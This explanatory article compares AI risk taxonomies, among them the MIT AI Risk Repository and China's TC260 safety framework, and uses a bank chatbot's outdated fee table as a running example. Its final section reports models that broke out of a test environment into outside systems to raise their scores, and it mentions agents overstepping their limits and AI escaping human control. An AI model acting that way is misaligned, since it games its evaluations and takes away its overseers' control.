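# Risk taxonomies for AI systems: how they divide risks and what they leave out

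## What AI risk taxonomies sort, and for whom

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting the ways AI can cause harm. Regulators use the categories to assign duties, auditors use them to decide what to test, and people who keep databases of AI accidents use them to label what went wrong. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks. The same event can fall into different categories in different taxonomies, even when their creators agree about what happened, because taxonomies can sort by different questions.

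Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks what it costs to send money abroad, and the chatbot finds last year's fee table in the bank's documents and answers €5. The fee is now €30. Another bank would have charged €10, but the customer trusts the answer, sends the money and ends up €20 worse off.

### Hazard, harm, risk and incident

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. In the bank's case, it is the old fee table, which is still among the documents the chatbot can search. The table became a hazard when the bank changed its fees, whether or not any customer asked about them. Harm is actual damage to people, organisations, property, rights or the environment. In this case, it is the €20.

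The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same wording. Suppose 1,000 customers a month ask about transfers, one in fifty gets the old figure, and each of those loses €20. The expected loss is €400 a month. A fault that cost a single customer €400 would have the same expected loss, but most people would consider it worse for the person affected, which is a reason to record likelihood and severity separately. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a language model that produces biased text as a hazard, and rates the risk "critical" because the resulting discrimination or incitement could injure several people.

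Some sources use these terms differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "risk source" for what other standards call a hazard. ISO 31073, the international standard on risk vocabulary, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, includes good effects as well as bad ones. A bank following that standard could list "the chatbot is more popular than planned" as a risk, but the AI Act's definition would exclude it.

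An incident is what a risk becomes once the harm is real. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drafted the definitions that matter most here. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health;
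- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the event could plausibly lead to such a harm but has not, it is an AI hazard. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the €20 loss makes the bank's case an incident, though a very minor one. If the customer had spotted the real fee on the confirmation screen and cancelled, the case would have been a near miss under the OECD's definitions, which counts as a hazard.

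### Model, system, user, society

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current models learn to do this from data. An AI system is the product around it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, where the system is the chatbot and the model inside it was at first GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4.

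The bank's system consists of a language model, a chat window and a search function that fetches documents for the model to use (retrieval-augmented generation). The model accurately reported what was in the table. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the fault, which was in the documents. Risks that arise from the trained model itself, such as its tendency to invent facts, are called model risks, although banks use that term more broadly. System risks arise from the product built around the model, including its data sources, tools and permissions.

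The user of an AI system is often not the person it affects, though the bank's customer is both. Golpayegani and colleagues work through an invented exam-monitoring tool that watches students by webcam and raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour. The provider is the company that develops the tool and puts it on the market, the deployer is the university that uses it for its exams, and the user is the instructor who receives the alarms. The student on camera is what they call an AI subject, as is anyone else in the room. A false alarm hurts the student, even though the student doesn't operate the tool.

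Society is everyone beyond that, including people who have no contact with the system. One outdated fee table doesn't harm society. If most banks bought the same chatbot and customers stopped believing any price they read online, that would harm society, and no single customer's complaint would reveal it.

### One event, five sortings

To sort things into classes, one must first choose which difference between them to sort by. In the textbook *Deductive Logic* (1888), Stock calls this the basis of the division and adds that it depends on the purpose in hand. In an AI risk taxonomy, this dividing principle is the question whose answer decides a risk's category, and five such questions are common.

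| Dividing principle | Typical categories | Where the bank's case goes |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the risk arise? | Model, system, user, society | System (its documents) |
| Who caused it, and did they mean to? | Human or AI; deliberate or accidental | Human, accidental |
| When does it arise? | Development, deployment, use | Use |
| What harm follows? | Physical, psychological, financial and so on | Financial |
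| Who suffers it? | Individual, group, organisation, society | Individual |

The event is the same in every row. The bank's case goes to whoever looks after the documents if the taxonomy uses the first principle, and to whoever handles customers' losses if it uses the fourth.

The placements are also open to argument. The cause could reasonably be classed as human, because staff forgot to remove the old table, or as AI, because the chatbot picked that table when the new one was also available. The risk could be placed in use, when the table went out of date, or in development, because the engineers who built the search function could have made it check dates. A dividing principle settles a category only if it comes with a rule about which part of the incident to consider.

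### Two meanings of "user risk"

"User risk" can mean a risk that users cause or a risk that users bear. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early attempt to map the field, puts these in separate areas among its six. One area covers users or product developers who try to do harm with a language model. Another covers conversational agents, and includes people who find a chatbot so human-like that they overestimate it and use it unsafely.

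Dissimilar risks can reasonably belong in the same category. *Astra* (2026) sorts risks partly by timing, and its "usage" stage includes both over-reliance on a system and the malicious use of one to spread disinformation. Both happen while people are using the system, but they differ in intent, which *Astra* records separately. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) gathers the risks that people on Reddit reported from their own use of seven chatbots.

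The case is a user risk in the sense that the bank's customer bore the loss. The bank might prefer to say that the customer caused the loss by not checking the official price list. The natural response would then be to warn users or limit what they may do, whereas if users are the ones at risk, the bank owes the customer a refund and should delete the old table.

### Levels and facets

Most taxonomies have levels. The AIAAIC repository holds more than 2,200 AI incidents from media coverage, and its companion taxonomy of harms has 9 categories and 69 subcategories. The bank's case could go under system risk, then data sources, then outdated data. Stock's rule is that each lower level needs a new dividing principle, because the level above has already used the old one.

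Arranging a taxonomy in levels saves repetition. Frické, in *Logical division*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), observes that whatever holds for a class holds for everything beneath it. If a law makes deployers responsible for data sources, it doesn't need a separate rule for fee tables, which are one kind of data source.

The alternative to a single tree is to use facets, which describe each item along several dimensions. The idea comes from the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan, who applied it to books in the 1930s after giving up on finding one right place for each. O'Reilly's *Faceted Classification* contrasts the question "Where do I put this?" with "How can I describe this?" In Frické's example, a jeweller sorts rings by price and, separately, by gemstone, so every ring gets one label from each scheme. For AI, Perset and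 Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm drawn from more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, including type, severity, who or what is harmed, geographic scale and reversibility. The bank's case is economic, minor, individual, local and reversible on these five dimensions, since the bank can pay the money back.

Facets need fewer definitions than an equally detailed single list. Five facets with four labels each require 20 definitions and can describe 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, whereas the list would need 1,024 entries. However, a risk with five labels does not fall into a single category, so an organisation that assigns each category to a different department still has to decide which label determines who handles the risk.

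### Two ideals, and how a list falls short of them

Logicians have long asked two things of a division. It should be exhaustive, so that every item fits some category, and it should be exclusive, so that no item fits two. If R is the set of all risks and C₁ to Cₙ are the categories, then

C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = R, and Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

An easy way to make a taxonomy exhaustive on paper is to add a category for everything else, but the risks in that category have nothing in common except that the author did not think of them. Without such a category, as Frické notes, it is hard to be sure that a division of anything in the observable world is complete. It is presumably even harder for AI risks, because new products keep bringing new ways to fail.

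Exclusivity usually fails because a list mixes dividing principles. Frické takes an example from the London Education Classification, which divided learners into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives. Three of those classes go by age, one by family and one by occupation, and a great many people belong to several. A risk list can make the same mistake without looking odd at all:

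- model risks
- system risks
- malicious use
- financial harm
- harm to consumers

The bank's case is a system risk, a financial harm and a harm to a consumer. If people can tick only one box per case, two careful people could easily choose different ones, and any count of "financial harm" made from their records would depend on who classified the cases.

Stock thought there was no better test of a division than to look for something that falls into two classes. Finding such a case shows that the division is faulty, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is sound. Stock's own example divides triangles into scalene, isosceles and equiangular, which mixes sides with angles but produces no overlap, because equal angles and equal sides always go together in a triangle. In most other subjects, a mixed division avoids overlap only by luck. Frické calls such a division fragile. A list that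 mixes nationalities with trades, for example, fails when someone has to classify a French artist.

Categories can still overlap when a taxonomy sorts risks by a single question. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) sorts risks by the part of the system responsible, and attributes a single privacy leak to the input module, the language model and the software toolchain, since all three can contribute to it. Sorting by which part failed first would place the leak in only one category, unless two parts failed together, but would leave out the other parts that contributed.

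How much exclusivity and exhaustiveness matter depends on what the classification is for. ISKO treats them as requirements of particular theories of classification, and libraries work without them. Frické mentions a volume of Keats's complete poetry and selected prose that the Dewey system places under English literature in general, because it fits none of the subclasses.

### What different readers need

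Regulators have the most use for exclusive categories, since duties depend on them. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes Canada's rules on automated decisions, which make federal agencies answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation for every project that automates a decision about people. The answers place the project in only one of four levels, each with its own requirements. Level I requires basic documentation, while Level IV, which covers matters such as parole, requires outside peer review and a human who can override the system. The Canadian scheme sorts whole systems by how risky they are. People call this risk classification, but they use the same term for sorting the risks of one system by kind.

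Auditors have to turn a category into a test. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), an evaluator must know what to measure, how to detect it and what to recommend, and a flat list that mixes risks with their causes is little help. For the bank, an auditor would measure how often customers get wrong prices, detect the errors by asking the chatbot about fees that have recently changed, and recommend removing old documents when new ones replace them.

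Developers mostly want to avoid overlooking a risk. Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue of risk sources to work as a checklist, and they say that its categories overlap and serve as a search aid. A gap in a checklist could do far more harm than overlap, which only adds a few minutes of repeated reading. Once something has gone wrong, developers want categories that help them find the faulty part.

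Incident databases classify incidents after the harm has happened. Golpayegani and colleagues trace many of the general taxonomies back to the need to label incidents consistently, and OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues for shared definitions so that regulators in different countries can use the same terms. The people labelling incidents usually know little beyond what became public. A newspaper story about the bank would report the wrong answer and the customer's €20, but it might well omit the fee table, since perhaps nobody outside the bank would know about it. The database would then have a firm entry for the harm but only a guess at the cause.

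## The MIT AI Risk Repository: sorting by cause and by type of risk

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of 1,725 risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and other institutions gathered from 74 earlier frameworks. It has one taxonomy for the causes of risks and another for their types, so someone who can only guess at the cause of an incident can still record its type with some confidence.

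### How the team built it

The repository began as a systematic review, a literature search that follows a plan written in advance. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report that they searched academic databases and preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which gave them 17,288 documents. They used software that learns from reviewers' choices to put the most promising papers first, and stopped after screening 7,945, when the last 50 had contained nothing relevant. Forty-three documents qualified, and recommendations had added another 31 by December 2025.

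Only 21 of the 74 frameworks came from the database search. The other 53 came through citations and recommendations, so a framework that nobody cited or recommended could easily be missing. The repository also excludes frameworks that are not in English or that cover a single industry, such as a taxonomy for medical diagnosis.

They then copied the categories and subcategories from each document, keeping the original wording. "Privacy risks" is one entry, and a subcategory about leaking sensitive information is another. If the same risk appears in five frameworks, it can be entered five times, so the number of different risks is smaller than 1,725. The total also depends on how finely each framework divides its risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, while the nine added that December contributed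 about 200.

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. They picked an existing taxonomy, tried to place the risks in it, changed the categories to account for what didn't fit, and tried again. For causes, they started with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, which sorts dangerous AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was deliberate action, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. After three rounds, they had separated the question of who caused the risk from whether it was intentional, and had added "other" as a possible answer to every question.

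To classify types of risk, the repository's team started with a 2022 taxonomy by DeepMind researchers, a successor to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Its six areas were all about language models. The risks that most often did not fit concerned unsafe or failing AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition and poor governance. The team added a seventh domain and several subdomains for them.

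Starting from an existing taxonomy saves time but also shapes the result. Three of the 74 frameworks come from the same series of DeepMind papers, and the finished domains unsurprisingly fit them well.

### Who, whether on purpose, and when

The causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk. Entity is whoever or whatever made the decision that led to it. Intent is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which the team takes to mean the point when end users, and not just developers, are using the product. These are the shares that Slattery and colleagues found among the 1,480 entries with enough detail to classify:

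| Question | First value | Second value | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, 38% | AI, 42% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

Three questions with three possible answers each give 27 combinations. The most common, with 18% of the entries, is a human acting intentionally after deployment, such as a swindler who uses a chatbot to write scam messages. The next most common, with 14%, is an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment. Seven combinations have less than 2% of the entries each, and six of those concern the period before deployment.

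Only about half of the entries fall into the eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2) that contain no "other". The rest have no definite answer to at least one of the three questions. "Other" is a catch-all category that groups unlike risks together. Under entity, it covers both risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting and risks whose source doesn't specify who was responsible. Under timing, it covers the energy that generative models consume both before and after deployment, alongside entries that don't mention timing. Anyone studying human-AI interaction would have to pick out those cases by hand.

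The bank chatbot incident was clearly unintentional and happened after deployment, but the entity could be human, AI or, if both were needed to cause it, "other". So this one small incident could reasonably fit three of the 27 combinations.

The coders avoided this problem by following each source's wording. This keeps the results faithful to the literature, but a change of wording can change the cause recorded for a risk. "Models reproduce stereotypes" would count as caused by AI, and "developers choose biased training data" as caused by humans, even if both sentences are about the same model. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human-caused share of risks with training requirements and the AI-caused share with technical standards. These shares seem too unreliable to guide regulation in this way, because they depend partly on how people phrase things.

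### Seven domains

The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table's third column shows each domain's share of all entries, and its last column shows the share of documents that mention the domain.

| Domain | Examples from its subdomains | Entries | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content | 14% | 70% |
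| Privacy and security | Leaks of sensitive information; attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud and scams; cyberattacks and weapons | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; declining job quality; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
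| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of robustness; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

The team first wanted a single taxonomy but gave up because some of the frameworks they had collected explained how AI becomes dangerous, others listed the damage it does, and neither sort could accommodate the other's categories. Privacy shows why both are useful. A model can memorise someone's medical record and repeat it by accident, or an attacker can write prompts to extract it. Both risks belong in the same privacy subdomain, and only the causal taxonomy separates them. But the causal taxonomy can't distinguish the attacker from a person who uses AI to design a weapon, since both are humans acting intentionally after deployment. The 27 causal combinations and 24 subdomains give 648 possible pairings.

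The domain taxonomy partly overlaps with the causal one. Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as classifying risks by their effects, but "malicious actors and misuse" is about who acts and why, which the causal taxonomy already records. "Governance failure", a subdomain of socioeconomic harm, is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself. Because the domains mix several dividing principles, some risks fit more than one. Weapons, for example, appear under misuse and again under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" in the seventh domain.

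The team acknowledge that many risks belong to several domains, but they assign each entry only to the one that seems most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both misinformation and misuse. The misinformation subdomain for false content covers only accidental falsehoods, so deliberate ones go to misuse. This is probably one reason misinformation is the smallest domain.

It is hard to say how often people would disagree about such choices. A single reviewer classified each entry, and the team have not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories, although in a separate test workers put about half of all cases in one MIT domain. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort an earlier version of the repository into the seven domains, and it agreed with the human coders 83% of the time. Many of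 the disagreements were reasonable. For example, one entry described how AI-generated content could spread false information, bias and private data, which fits misinformation, discrimination and privacy. The coders chose discrimination and GPT-4o chose misinformation.

### What frameworks mention, and how often

The five subdomains that appear in more than half of the documents are unfair discrimination (63%), cyberattacks and weapons (60%), privacy (56%), lack of capability or robustness (56%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (51%). AI welfare, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient, appears in only two documents (3%). Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7%. Unequal performance across groups and the loss of a shared reality each appear in 16%.

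A typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The checklist by Gipiškis and colleagues covers the most, with 20, and omits AI welfare and three others. Low coverage isn't always a fault. One of the documents that cover only one subdomain is a long study of multi-agent risks, where readers wouldn't expect a discussion of carbon emissions.

A risk's share of the entries can differ considerably from the share of documents that mention it. False or misleading information and multi-agent risks each make up 3% of the entries, but false or misleading information appears in 37% of the documents and multi-agent risks in 7%, because a few documents divide multi-agent risks into many entries. The share of documents is the better guide to what frameworks leave out.

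Neither number measures how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries and cyberattacks and weapons for 5%, but that doesn't make toxic content the greater danger. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't record likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, and they want later work to add estimates of the first two. Until then, an organisation can use the repository to check whether it has overlooked a risk, but it will have to decide for itself which risks to deal with first.

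### Incidents under the same labels

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. Simon Mylius, a researcher with the MIT project, used automated classification to apply both taxonomies to its incidents, and the database gives results for 988 of them. About 97% happened after deployment, compared with 62% of the risks in the literature. The gap is expected because faults that developers catch before release rarely become news.

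The entity labels are stranger, because the classifier labeled AI as the cause of 699 incidents and humans as the cause of 281, yet marked 416 as intentional. Even if every human-caused incident was intentional, the classifier must have labeled at least 127 incidents as both caused by AI and intentional. In some of these, a person may have deliberately used AI to do harm and the classifier labeled the AI as the cause.

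The five largest domains account for 948 of the incidents. If each incident has one domain, only 40 incidents, or 4%, involve human-computer interaction or socioeconomic harm. Those two domains make up 26% of the entries in the literature. Researchers may be worrying about harms that rarely happen, or the harms may happen in ways that incident reports record poorly.

The AI Incident Tracker, the MIT project's tool for rating how serious each incident was, supports the second explanation. It uses 13 types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the types come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The project added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

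The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the scale cannot capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. If 10,000 firms each hire one fewer junior employee because of AI, 10,000 jobs are lost, probably without any incident report. Employment statistics might show this loss, but rating more incidents or rating them more accurately would not.

A language model rates each incident from the reports. It agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is encouraging if the experts agree often. Adding up the totals for each type of harm counts some incidents more than once, because one incident can cause several types. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the bank's case would be rated as a small financial loss and as negligible in most of the other 12 types. People submit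 reports voluntarily, so the database will over-represent the incidents they notice and care about.

### Laws under the same labels

The MIT project and CSET have also applied the risk categories to laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a mapping of more than 1,000 such documents from AGORA, an archive with material from the United States and elsewhere. The mapping covers the risks in each document, the actors and industries involved, the stage of an AI system's life and the document's legislative status.

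Because the same categories are applied to research, incidents and laws, readers can check whether legislators are dealing with the harms that people report. The answer would still depend on what counts as covering a risk. If any mention counts, a law that only names fraud in its preamble is grouped with one that fines companies for failing to prevent it, though only the second imposes a duty. Legislative status helps a little, because it separates rules in force from proposals.

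### What developers write down

Rao and colleagues compared researchers' risks and reported incidents with the risks that developers themselves describe. They took the developers' descriptions from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Models there usually come with a model card, a short document about what the model does and where it fails. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section related to risk, and 52,983 of those sections were just the site's blank template. After removing copies, the team had 2,672 cards with their own text on risk. GPT-4o extracted the individual risks and people checked them, which produced a catalog of 2,863 risks.

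For the comparison, the team used 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about bias and about models not working properly. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks they named and 27% of incidents, while AI system safety, failures and limitations made up 37% and 24%. Their concerns can be very specific, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the units, often parts of words, in which a model reads text), or a bias towards female anime characters. The largest mismatches were elsewhere:

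| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook misuse. The evidence about developers is fairly strong, even though this comparison counted copied text each time it appeared. The evidence about researchers is weaker, because the gap between 17% and 22% is small and the two numbers measure different things. A hundred people falling for the same scam can produce a hundred incidents, but one entry in a framework is enough to cover it.

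The case against the researchers is stronger for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone. This subdomain covers one of the most commonly reported ways AI hurts people, with 15% of the incidents in the comparison, but only 37% of the documents in the current repository have an entry in it.

Researchers name far more socioeconomic harm than the incidents would suggest, and Rao and colleagues side with the researchers. Such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a particular system, so news reports will tend to miss them.

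Developers' descriptions of risks may also be too vague to be useful. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". That could lead to a fake video of a politician or a deepfake scam like the one that cost immigrants in Canada thousands of dollars, but it could equally describe the model working as intended. Rao and colleagues recommend that every description of a risk include at least the situation in which the harm might occur. For this model, that could be a criminal using a generated face to pose as an investment adviser. The developer could then test for that use, and a platform could look for it.

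## China's safety framework: risks in the technology, in its use and in society

China's national framework for AI safety sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology, in the way people use it, or in society once its use has spread. For example, whether a model that generates realistic faces does harm depends on both the model and its use, and the framework puts these in separate categories.

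National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) wrote the framework. It writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided risks into two groups, and Version 2.0 added a third in September 2025. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced Version 2.0 a year later, keeping the three groups and adding many new entries.

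### Where each risk arises

| Group | Where the risk arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models, algorithms, data, computing facilities | False output, bias, poisoned training data |
| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | Agents with too many permissions, AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Society, the environment, culture and ethics | Job losses, energy use, loss of human control |

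Inherent risks come from flaws or weaknesses in the technology. TC260 lists 17 of them in version 3.0, in four sets:

- Models can hallucinate (present false statements as fact), have weak safety mechanisms, obey malicious instructions hidden in their input, or behave in ways nobody intended.
- Algorithms can be hard to explain, biased, or easily thrown off by unusual conditions.
- Data can be false, of unknown origin, badly labelled or poisoned by an attacker. This set also includes leaks of personal information, and AI-generated training data that makes later models worse.
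- Computing facilities and software components can have security holes, and foreign governments can cut off the supply of chips and software.

The last of these fits oddly among technical flaws, because an export ban can cut off the supply of chips that have no defect.

Application risks are supposed to come from use. In version 3.0 they include risks from AI agents, AI-controlled robots and other machines (embodied AI), and cyberattacks that AI makes easier. For example, an agent might have permissions it doesn't need, or someone with little technical skill might launch a complicated attack by describing it in ordinary language.

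Some of the application risks have little to do with how people use the product. A surgical robot with a hardware fault can injure a patient even if the surgeon does everything right. TC260 also lists insecure plug-ins, the add-ons that agents use, as an inherent risk, but hijacked or poisoned plug-ins as an application risk. The application group has partly become a list of product types, which is convenient for a company that makes robots but blurs the line between the technology and its use.

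Derivative risks are the wider effects of AI. Version 2.0 of the framework included job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Version 3.0 also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

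The bank chatbot's error is hard to classify. Its answer didn't match reality, which is part of TC260's description of hallucination, but the model correctly reported what was in the fee table. The data risks cover false training data and attackers who tamper with a document library, but none of the 17 inherent risks clearly covers a genuine document that has gone out of date.

The 26 risks in version 1.0 also leave out governments' surveillance of their own citizens, although TC260 does list "cognitive warfare", which covers fake news, extremist content and interference in other countries' affairs. TC260 is a committee under the internet regulator, so it was never likely to list the state as a source of risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025) observe in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding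 AI rules.

### Why TC260 added a third group

Several of the risks now called derivative were already in version 1.0, where TC260 listed them as "ethical risks" under application. They include social discrimination, disruption to employment and education, and loss of human control over AI. This may be why Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as already having three groups of risks, although that version's text has two.

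The old placement led to some strange remedies. Version 1.0 ends with a table that matches every risk to technical countermeasures. For upheaval in employment and education, which TC260 calls a challenge to the "traditional social order", the table lists filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination, and giving AI systems in key sectors emergency controls. None of this would help a bookkeeper replaced by accounting software, because the software works properly and the employer uses it as intended.

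A third group, new in version 2.0, covers risks to society, including the loss of jobs. Sheehan and Singer consider its treatment of jobs a marked improvement on the brief and ambiguous reference in version 1.0, because it openly predicts a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". But the main benefit of sorting risks by origin is that it shows which companies can address them, and this benefit is lost in the new group because no company can repair a labour market.

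### From a category to a repair

A category that names a component also identifies the people who control that component and can usually fix it. For example, the developer can correct badly labelled training data that causes errors in a model, while whoever runs the computing platform would handle errors caused by an attack on it. TC260 builds version 3.0 around this idea, giving each of the three groups of risks its own set of technical countermeasures.

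Two technical taxonomies use the same principle. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui et al., 2024) divides a system into input, language model, toolchain and output modules. A malicious prompt belongs to the input module, where a filter might catch it. A security hole in a software library belongs to the toolchain, where the library's maintainers can patch it.

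IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue, groups risks under training data, inference (when a finished model responds to requests), output, non-technical and agentic. Poisoned data is the responsibility of the team that assembled the data, and prompt attacks that of whoever runs the model. "Non-technical" is a catch-all category, because it rules out a technical cause without indicating who should act. "Agentic" describes a type of product, so the Atlas mixes dividing principles, much as China's application group does. The EU AI Act makes a simpler division, with separate rules for models and for systems.

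A risk can be paired with a weak countermeasure. Version 2.0 warned that flaws in open-source models could spread to products built on them. Its remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. An assessment might find the flaw, but somebody would still have to fix it in every product.

### Who has to do what, and how urgently

Version 1.0 has separate guidelines for four kinds of people and organisations:

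| Who | Guidelines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | Test regularly; be able to return to an earlier version |
| Service providers | 10 | Publish a product's limits; report incidents to the authorities |
| Users in key sectors | 9 | Audit systems; be able to switch quickly to human methods |
| General users | 6 | Read the terms of service; avoid entering sensitive information |

TC260 uses "user" for both a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and a person talking to a chatbot on a phone, but it sensibly asks much more of the hospital, which other frameworks would call a deployer.

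Version 2.0 replaced the four roles with stages in a system's life, from research and development to everyday use, and version 3.0 keeps that arrangement. SESEC expects the change to leave fewer gaps. For example, a hospital that retrains a model on its own records is both a user and a developer, and it can now follow the development guidelines for the retraining. But several companies may be involved in one stage, and each could assume that another is responsible.

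Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where an organisation uses the AI, how capable it is and how widely people use it, so two risks in the same category can have very different grades. For example, a false answer from a small museum's chatbot and one from a diagnostic system in a thousand hospitals are both hallucinations, but the second would presumably have a much higher grade. None of the three criteria directly measures how often a system fails, so two diagnostic systems with very different error rates could have the same grade.

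Version 3.0 puts more weight on matching measures to grades, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by China's national radio network. In the same report, Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped write the framework, describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

The framework is not binding. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow. The framework's influence comes largely through technical standards. Sheehan and Singer report that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards it would need, and that some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days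 after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

China does have binding rules on some of the same subjects. Interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of technology news. Version 2.0 had warned about emotional dependence on such services ten months earlier, but the measures are separate regulation, and the overlap doesn't show that the warning led to them.

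### One fault in several categories

Sorting risks by origin works best when each risk has one origin, but many harms require both a flaw in a model and a particular use. For example, a surgical robot might cut in the wrong place because the model guiding it hallucinates. A reliable model wouldn't have caused that injury, and a hallucination in a conversation about poetry wouldn't have injured anyone.

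TC260 lists hallucination twice. It is the first of the inherent model risks, and it appears again under application as one of the reasons a robot might injure someone in a factory, an operating theatre or traffic. Listing it twice is reasonable because the developer can make the model hallucinate less often and a hospital using it can keep a surgeon in control. But neither entry establishes who must act first, so after an injury in surgery the developer and the hospital could blame each other.

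The two entries can also lead to very different remedies. Version 1.0 lists hallucination as a model risk and pairs it with better explanations of how the model works and stricter development standards. It also lists hallucinations in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as an application risk, but the only measure the table gives for these is tracing how people use AI systems, to prevent uses such as making nuclear or chemical weapons. That would not help a misdiagnosed patient. The table may simply contain a mistake, because the neighbouring measure, which limits a service to the setting it was designed for, would fit much better. Still, a hospital that looked up its problem under "application" would miss the measures that deal with the model.

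Some events could belong to all three groups. In version 3.0, TC260 illustrates one inherent risk, a model behaving in ways nobody intended, with models that broke out of a test environment and got into real outside systems to raise their test scores. Agents that overstep their limits and attack computer systems on their own are an application risk, and AI escaping human control is a derivative one. For the same course of events, the categories cover what was wrong with the model, what it did, and where such behaviour might eventually lead. A company that recorded only one of these would lose information it needs to prevent a repeat.

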